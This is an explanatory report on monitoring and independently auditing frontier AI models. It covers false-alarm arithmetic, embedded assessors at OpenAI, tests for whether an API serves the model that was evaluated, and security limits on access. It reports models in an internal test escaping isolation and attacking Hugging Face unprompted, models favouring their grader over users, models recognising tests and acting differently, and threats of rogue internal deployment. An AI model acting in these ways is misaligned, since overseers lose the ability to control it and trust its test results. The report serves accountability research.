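Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. If agents take 10 million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day.

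| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All actions | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of roughly 10,100 alerts (0.94%) are real. At five minutes per alert, checking the day's alerts would take about 840 hours, the work of 105 people on eight-hour shifts. If the monitor blocked actions instead of raising alerts, it would stop about 105 harmless actions for every harmful one.

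Catching more of the harmful actions would barely increase the share of alerts that are real, because a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 105,000.

A second, slower and more careful monitor can do much of that work. Suppose it examines only the 10,100 alerts, confirms 95% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones, which a small team could review in two eight-hour shifts. However, the two monitors together miss about 10 harmful actions a day instead of five. The calculation assumes that they make different mistakes. If both tend to flag the same unusual but harmless actions, far more false alarms will remain. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers use the same principle of a second check.

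### Who can watch a whole deployment

Each of these interfaces gives a customer information about its own use of a model. Anthropic's Compliance API accepts only keys that the customer's owners or administrators create. OpenAI lets a customer fetch an alert only with a key for the project that triggered it. Copilot Studio contacts a monitor only after the customer's administrator has connected it.

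Security vendors may see more than any one of their customers does. CrowdStrike can serve many organisations through the same Microsoft interface, and Anthropic invites security and compliance companies to build products that connect to its Compliance API. A large vendor might therefore notice the same fault at several clients. But it works for those clients under contract, and it doesn't see the traffic of businesses that haven't hired it or of people using a chatbot at home.

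The difference matters for faults that are rare at any one business. Suppose 1,000 businesses share the 10 million daily actions equally. Each would have one harmful action every ten days on average, among about 100 false alarms. If a model update doubled the rate, a typical business would go from one case in ten days to two, which it could easily attribute to chance. The developer would see the daily total rise from 100 to 200.

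No independent body appears to have a live view of traffic to any of the large developers' models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company has invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems, among other things, but testing a monitoring system is different from watching the traffic continuously.

### Usage data and incident reports

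Developers publish some figures on how people use their models. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts samples of Claude conversations by the kind of work involved. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which implied about 1.2 million people a week.

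No outside researcher could have produced that figure from an API account, and it is useful to anyone deciding how much the problem matters. But OpenAI chose the definition, the sample and the date of publication. An outsider can't apply a broader definition to the same conversations, or check whether the rate rose after a particular update. Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to false alarms, as the example of the 10 million actions shows. If 0.15% of users fitted a definition, and a classifier flagged all of them but also 0.1% of everyone else, the count would be about two-thirds too high. Developers can correct for this by having people check a sample, but outsiders need to know the error rate to judge the result.

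Incident reports give more detail about individual failures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal hacking test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

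That disclosure concerned a test inside the company, so it doesn't show how often customers' agents exceed their instructions. Incident reports can't provide that rate, because they describe only the cases that someone noticed and decided to publish. Flaw reports from outside testers have the same limitation.

### The privacy case for the limit

There are good reasons not to give an outside body a live feed of conversations. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and companies give agents unreleased code and customer records. A hospital's patients may have agreed to let the hospital and its supplier handle their data, but not to let a research institute read it. Each additional copy of the data is also another target for thieves. Microsoft warns customers that even a security provider they choose may store data outside their region and under policies different from Microsoft's.

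Customers who choose stricter privacy already get weaker monitoring. OpenAI's alerts to customers with zero data retention don't include a reason, and Anthropic's transcripts omit these customers' sessions. Many of these customers presumably have the most sensitive data, so they would be harmed most if an agent sent it to the wrong place.

Privacy is a much weaker argument against sharing totals. OpenAI already labels each alert with a type of concern and a model name. It could give an independent body daily alert counts for each model without revealing any prompts, provided it withheld counts small enough to identify a customer.

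Raw alert counts would be a poor measure of harm, though. If harmful actions in the earlier example doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the monitor would catch 190 instead of 95, and total alerts would rise from about 10,100 to 10,200. False alarms would typically vary by about 100 a day through chance alone, so an outsider watching the daily total could easily miss the change. A count of confirmed cases would show the increase clearly, but confirming a case usually requires someone to read what the user asked for and what the agent did.

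## Assessors working inside the company

An outsider who works in a developer's office, on the developer's computers, can read records that the company would never send out. GovAI, an AI governance non-profit, sees this as one of the main advantages of embedded assessments. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that on-site work can combine deeper access with stronger security controls.

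Evaluators also wanted to study things they could not access through any endpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only a finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, and Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

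Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. An evaluator could send a million prompts to an endpoint without learning whether the developer's monitors cover every internal use of the model or how staff respond to alerts.

Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which left Apollo unsure how to interpret GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour. An assessor who can read records of a model's everyday work inside the company can see how it behaves in situations that look less like tests.

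Other faults appear only as a trend over the course of training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) briefly describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. Researchers needed checkpoints from several stages of training to see this.

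### The September 2026 pledges

In May, METR drew on one embedded red-teaming exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report*. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed the use of embedded evaluators. Anthropic was the first to announce a programme, while the field was still alarmed by the Hugging Face attack. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), company leaders presented embedded evaluators as the first step towards pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

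The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, followed on September 18. It cites posts by Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as calls for embedding outside organisations. These posts fall well short of an agreement that names an assessor, sets a start date and lists the systems the company will open.

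Since then, METR has published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reported that the November 5 assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. But NPR treats the assessment as an example of outside evaluation in general, so its coverage doesn't show that Anthropic has kept its promise to embed assessors.

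### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the programme met its commitments under a White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation had argued that developers need to be able to make four claims about a model before they can safely continue. The pilot tests close versions of them:

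- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI said it would give Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and OpenAI's monitoring systems, including the behaviour they had flagged. Apollo would also get computing power and access to researchers who could explain the context. It plans one public report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

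METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records and the transcripts of the model's attempts at training tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR decides what to look for in it. They have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, after an earlier exercise.

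Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. A company's report that its model almost never deceives people means little unless the test could have caught a deceptive model. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its risks are under control. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.

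Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, at OpenAI and analyse OpenAI's models with its own software. No public interface allows this kind of analysis on a closed model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

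### What the assessors can publish

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If material is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that one training task rewarded a model for deleting its logs. Apollo can't publish this based only on the engineer's statement. It must first confirm the claim independently, perhaps from the training records, or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said.

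Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and a report that repeated office rumors would deserve little trust. It works well when the records exist and Apollo can open them, but badly for what people know and nobody wrote down, which is a large part of what interviews are meant to find out.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, since risks from internal use were a main reason for embedding assessors. The public won't see the full findings, but they will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should see them.

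### What evaluators had asked for

The forum's signatories and GovAI had both published their terms by September 21, almost two months before OpenAI announced its own.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same relevant systems, data, tools and premises as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Parity with staff who do similar assessments, or with senior alignment researchers | Selected systems for each assessor; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
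| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Employee-like access to staff | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved employees |
| Length | No set length | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Full editorial control, with time-limited redactions on a few listed grounds | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Public reports from Apollo and Transluce, with redactions; no Transluce results on internal-only models |
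| Independence | No other significant business with the company and no reward that depends on findings | Terms agreed in advance that protect independence | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI approves its staff |
| Disagreements | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Clear ways to escalate | Transluce can go directly to the board's safety committee |

OpenAI's terms come closest to what GovAI wants in how they handle disagreements. Transluce normally has to start with its contact at the company, but it can raise a concern with the committee if that isn't enough. The terms differ most in length, because GovAI wants assessors to track changes over time and follow up on fixes, and six weeks is too short for that.

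The forum's list includes funding that evaluators can count on even after they publish something unflattering, one protection with no obvious counterpart in the pilot. Transluce avoids part of the problem by refusing payment, but OpenAI still controls whether the larger assessment in 2027 goes ahead.

The two sets of recommendations agree partly because the same people wrote or endorsed them. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote GovAI's paper and signed the letter. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce also signed, in a personal capacity, and organisations like theirs would carry out the assessments. Their self-interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and some of those conditions, such as the ban on other significant business, would cost evaluators money.

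### The argument over "employee-level" access

Critics of the pilot mostly compare it with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on Apollo's approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

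The rule about approved employees could do more damage than the missing Slack account. In October, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. An employee with that fear is unlikely to approach an assessor who must tell the company about the conversation.

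OpenAI says it grants access based on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". The company also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to before letting outsiders near unreleased models and training methods.

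The forum's signatories ask for parity only "for the purposes of their evaluations", accept exceptions for customers' data, and allow redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Apollo's own principles also build an assessment around specific safety claims. The signatories and OpenAI disagree mainly about who decides what is relevant. Under OpenAI's approach, the company draws up a list in advance. Under parity, an assessor who finds something odd in a training log can follow it into any system that a senior employee on the same job could open. A list is a poor way to find problems that OpenAI hasn't thought of, though it may be good enough for checking a claim that OpenAI has already made.

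By early December Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about the list. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, who heads research at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued.

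Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might widen the access later. But the company's November list, which also applied only to the first stage, covered several models, evaluation results and monitoring systems, so the offer has shrunk if Meinke's description is accurate. Access to one part of one training run could help to test Apollo's claim about training incentives, but it would provide almost no evidence about how models behave in internal use. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

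Outsiders can follow this argument because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI's earlier contracts with evaluators made such terms confidential.

### On-site work compared with an API

The most obvious gain is time. Six people working for four months put in roughly 500 working days between them, whereas Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The assessors can also see how a model came to behave as it does. A tester with an endpoint might find that a model cheats on programming tasks, while METR might learn from the training transcripts when the cheating began, which tasks rewarded it and whether OpenAI's monitors detected it.

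Assessors inside the company could also make outside testing more useful. People with only API access can't tell how good OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests are, so readers have to take the scores largely on trust. If Transluce finds that one test misses obvious manipulation, outside researchers will know to discount its score and may be able to build a better test for the public endpoint.

But very few people can take part in on-site work. OpenAI chose four organisations, and GovAI warns that embedded assessments will need many more capable evaluators than exist now. Anthropic's jailbreak contest drew far more people than a company would let into its offices. Hundreds of strangers with ordinary access may well be better at finding an unusual jailbreak than six experts on site.

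The results are also hard to repeat. Once METR's assessors leave, nobody outside OpenAI can return to that training run and check whether they misread it, whereas another team can rerun a published set of questions through an API for as long as the developer keeps serving the same model. Transluce's tests on released models are a partial exception, because others could try them from outside.

Embedding assessors in a company does not directly help researchers the company has not invited. A team like Masakhane's, which needed no developer's permission for its tests, could join an embedded programme only if a company wanted the team's question answered. AI Evaluator Forum signatories and Transluce both say that embedding should add to broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

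An assessor who works alongside a company's staff may soften a finding in the hope of getting a job there. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which presumably delay a move from assessor to employee. These measures can't do much to keep friendliness with staff, or the wish to be invited back, from influencing the findings.

Assessors who stay long enough and have access to the code and monitoring records could check whether the company fixes the problems they find. They would also see unannounced fixes, which the Belfer Center's researchers had no way to count. Transluce's six weeks will end in January, probably before OpenAI has time to fix anything substantial.

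## Whether the tested model is the one users get

Assessors' results describe only the system that answered their prompts, whether they work inside OpenAI's offices or from an ordinary account. Users may get a different system because the developer has changed the weights since the test, another model is answering under the same name, or the same model is running with different settings and safeguards.

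### How a test result stops applying

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists practical problems that hinder evaluators. Providers add new reasoning settings without warning, which breaks assumptions that used to be safe. Some API bugs appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours, and very large, slow models can time out. Overloaded providers may, without telling anyone, swap in a weaker model or a quantized one, which stores its weights as less precise numbers to save memory and computing power. Rate limits can be far too low for a proper test, and an update partway through can invalidate earlier results. The list draws partly on the authors' own experience and doesn't show how common each problem is.

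These faults can change a score substantially. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested the model Nemotron 3 Ultra on arithmetic problems that it had to solve with software tools. The model reached the step limit in 79 runs and stopped without answering in another 49. It was correct in 83.1% of all runs, but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer. Someone who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge the model.

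When a model's safeguards cause it to refuse a request, testers can have the request retried on another model. For Claude Fable 5, the other model was the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. The resulting score is a fair guide to what a customer gets, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

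A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts models with downloadable weights, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with twice as many parameters. It announced the change in its public changelog. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) had detected the switch from the endpoint's answers alone, as they report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

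Developers often offer both dated versions of a model and an alias, a general name that they can point at a new version. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) used an alias to reach Claude Opus 5.5, and therefore warns that its results describe the model as Anthropic served it on November 2, 2026.

### Different answers from an unchanged model

A tester who gets a different answer to the same question can't assume that the model has changed. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a model to rank ten candidate solutions, then sent the same requests the next day. The two sets of rankings agreed at 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zhu and Zhang had set a minimum of 0.99 in advance.

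In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed at 0.805 and repeats on different days at 0.800, so an overnight update doesn't seem to explain the differences. Three other providers had similar problems. A likely cause is that servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly alters the rounding in the calculations. Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, but it helped only when the server wasn't busy.

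The task was close to a worst case, because many of the candidates were nearly tied and a tiny numerical difference could reorder them. Most safety tests are less sensitive to such differences, but a tester looking for a change still needs to know how much an unchanged endpoint's answers vary. Some APIs return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration that produced an answer, but Zhu and Zhang found that it did not predict whether the answers would be stable.

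### The two-sample test

Statisticians have a standard way to tell a real change from noise, which is to compare two collections of answers instead of two single answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted it to language models. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose some prompts. The team's main set was 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
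2. Collect answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, using the same settings. The team took an average of ten answers per prompt from each, or 250 from each source, and limited each answer to 50 tokens.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs from the trusted copy, for pairs from the API, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
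5. Shuffle the answers randomly between the two sources many times and repeat the calculation. If the real result is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API. If both sources run the same model, mixed pairs should also match at about 12, and the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 9 positions, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The shuffling shows whether a 6 could easily arise by chance.

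The team first tried the test on models it had altered itself, by quantizing them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a mild form of compression that many users accept.

In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. The team accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as genuine and used a stricter threshold of 1%. Eleven endpoints still differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one of them differed from those of the real Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than $1.

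A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. The company may have compressed the model, fine-tuned it or made a mistake in the sampling software. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says Together learned of the research only when it became public.

A provider can evade this test by using a quantized copy for only some of its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a genuine Llama model with those from a quantized copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models' text from the originals' were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable,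 because a provider can put a false name in the system prompt.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

By 2026 researchers could detect smaller substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer from an API by how unlikely the advertised model would be to write it, using the company's own copy of that model. An honest provider's sampling settings shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for that shift and counts the answers that still look unusual.

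With 200 requests, costing under $0.16 in API charges, API-TAIL detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged endpoints with no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. Under the same allowances for legitimate variation, the 2024 test never detected a 10% substitution. Neither did the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which compares each API answer with about 100 from a local copy of the model. But in one set-up, API-TAIL never detected a 10% substitution by the previous version of the same model.

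Other tests look for any change over time and don't need a copy of the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply, along with its log-probability and those of the most likely alternatives, and looked for lasting shifts in the average log-probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for running the 2024 test every hour.

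They found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four companies about earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. All but three of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, and they found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The evidence of undisclosed changes is therefore mostly about companies that host other developers' models, and much less about how the leading developers serve their own.

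The 2026 test that detected Together's switch needs only text output. At a temperature of zero, where the server always chooses the most likely token, a model should normally give the same answer every time, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer flips between them. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie. Chauvin and colleagues monitored such prompts on 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

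Neither of these methods would work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which lacks both log-probabilities and sampling settings. The tie-based test also requires the first word the model writes, which testers can't see when a provider hides the chain of thought.

Reasoning settings need their own test, because a request for "high" effort costs more than one for "low" and the buyer can't see how much reasoning took place. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Its test sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the customer paid for and once at a lower one. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. Ignoring ties, the higher-effort answer would then be better seven times in a row only 0.8% of the time.

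Six of seven commercial relays failed to show the expected difference between effort settings on at least one model. Some relays had reduced the effort, while others had increased it on low-effort requests, which raises the bill when customers pay by the token. Passing the test is limited evidence that a relay applies the requested setting, since a relay that cut "max" to "high" could still beat a "low" request. The test doesn't require a copy of the model, so it works on closed models.

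The difficulty in most checks on a closed model is finding something to compare it with. *KBF* (2026) describes how to record a model's fingerprint from an endpoint the tester trusts, using questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. The fingerprint can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a dishonest developer if it was recorded from the developer's own endpoint.

Evaluators with early access are better placed to check whether the public model is the one they tested. Gao and colleagues point out that an API's answers can be compared with an earlier sample from the same API. An evaluator could save a few hundred harmless answers from a pre-release endpoint and compare them with the public endpoint's answers after launch. This would cost very little and would show whether a later checkpoint had replaced the tested one, if the developer disclosed the settings and let the evaluator keep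 the answers.

### When the provider can recognise a test

A developer that gives evaluators a special endpoint knows that every request to it is a test. A dishonest developer could put a better-behaved model there, although none of these studies caught one doing so. Even an honest developer may run the endpoint on separate, lightly used servers, where evaluators would miss faults that affect paying customers, such as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025. Testers in Anthropic's bug bounty have to trust the company that their alias mirrors the live system.

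Testers who use ordinary accounts hide their identity, but the provider may still recognize the test from its prompts. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with published benchmarks, send the matches to the genuine model and send all other prompts to a cheaper one. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be even easier to spot. Writing new questions helps, but an account that sends hundreds of questions about growing pathogens will look unusual however the tester words them.

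### When the model can recognise a test

A model can still recognize a test that has been hidden from its provider. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer a leading model.

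Some of this may come from the format of the transcripts. About 44% of the real conversations involved agents, many of them writing code, compared with 24% of the tests. Many of the tests were short questions. The ratings also depended on which model wrote a real transcript, and the team corrected for this only partly. Most importantly, the researchers directly asked the models whether a transcript came from a test. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, or may not act differently if it does.

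Developers have looked for signs during tests that a model is aware of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations seemed largely to separate tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

Much of this awareness doesn't appear in what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in behavioural tests the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, while in another 6.5% only its activations suggested awareness. On these figures, an outside evaluator without access to activations could detect only about one case in seven.

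Another approach is to compare tests with real traffic. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers checked how often the model said it was in a test. Except in jailbreak tests, the rate in their safety tests was about the same as on prompts from real use. This comparison helps check whether a test looks artificial, but it requires deployment traffic, which outsiders rarely have.

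A model that is aware it's being tested may behave better than it would with users, and Apollo couldn't rule this out for GPT-6 Astra. A model may also behave worse in a test, because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real.

### What the remedies cost and prove

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. From the second level up, auditors must verify that the model they examine is the one the company deploys. They loosely estimate that a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more, but that includes months of work besides this check. Developers and testers can do parts of the check for much less.

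| Remedy | Main cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Chips that keep serving an old model | Nothing by itself, because it is a promise |
| Signed statement of which model answered | Very little | That the provider made the statement |
| Blind testing through ordinary accounts | Normal API prices and a risk of suspension | What those accounts received at the time |
| Trusted hardware | About 3% of output in one small test | Which software and weights were running, if the chip is secure |
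| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes of computing per proof | That particular weights produced the answer |

Version pinning guarantees that an endpoint will keep serving the same model and settings for a stated time. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access lets other researchers repeat an evaluation after a newer model has come out, and makes it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. Pinning doesn't remove noise, since Zhu and Zhang's same-day repeats varied even though they all went to one dated version. It can also conflict with safety, because a developer that discovers a jailbreak will want to update its classifiers at once. A sensible guarantee might therefore keep the weights fixed but allow changes to the safeguards, with a public record of each change.

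With signed statements, the provider attaches the exact model version and a digital signature to each answer. The signature stops the provider from later denying what it said, which could matter in a contract dispute, but the statement could still be false. It would be more useful if it included a hash of the weights, which would change if any of the weights did. An evaluator could then publish the hash of the model it tested, and customers could check that their answers carried the same hash.

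Blind testing is the only remedy in the table that needs no cooperation from the provider, but it is limited to released models with all their safeguards on, and dangerous questions can get the account suspended. It therefore works best as a check on other tests. An evaluator could run the harmless part of its test through both a special endpoint and an ordinary account and compare the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping tests secret in a different way, by running them in a secure environment where the company can't watch or influence them.

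Trusted hardware can back up a provider's statement about which model it is running. The chip runs the model in a protected area, measures the software and weights loaded there, and signs the result with a key that the provider can't alter. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the server produced 943 tokens a second with protection and 971 without it. With one request at a time, protection reduced the speed by 15%. The leading models are far larger and run on many chips, so the slowdown could be quite different for them.

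Users of such a system have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's provider. They also need a published hash to compare with the chip's measurement. The proof covers only what runs inside the protected area, so if the classifiers or the system prompt are outside it, the provider can still change them unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tested protected evaluations on H100 chips with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

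A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider prove mathematically that certain weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a chipmaker. In a 2024 system that Chauvin and colleagues cite, producing a proof took several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is much too slow for a chatbot, although a provider could prove a small random sample of its answers. A tester who has the weights can use a method that needs less computation. In *DiFR* (2025), the tester and the provider share the random seed that determines how the server draws each token, so the tester can rerun the model and check whether nearly the same tokens come out.

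All of these methods check whether the model is the same, so none would expose a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The evaluator and the user would have used the same weights, so the hashes would match. Evaluators can reduce that risk only by making their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, or by studying records of the model's behaviour outside tests.

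## Security, misuse and commercial limits on access

Outsiders who can check a model's weights, reasoning or training records could also steal or misuse them. Developers and researchers give six main reasons for limiting this access, some much better documented than others.

| Reason for limiting access | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Leaks of trade secrets | Real leaks through employees, contractors and researchers who received weights; leaks through an evaluator's API account are mostly hypothetical |
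| Misuse of models without safeguards | Criminals have misused ordinary models; misuse by evaluators is hypothetical |
| Copying a model from its outputs | Experiments on commercial models, and detailed accusations by companies and governments |
| Staff time and computing power | Plausible, but argued without cost figures |
| Delayed releases | Plausible, and consistent with the short testing periods |
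| Damage to reputation | Asserted, and hard to separate from the protection of secrets |

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes several leaks. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The study also cites US charges against a former Google employee accused of stealing details of the company's AI data centres, and an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone.

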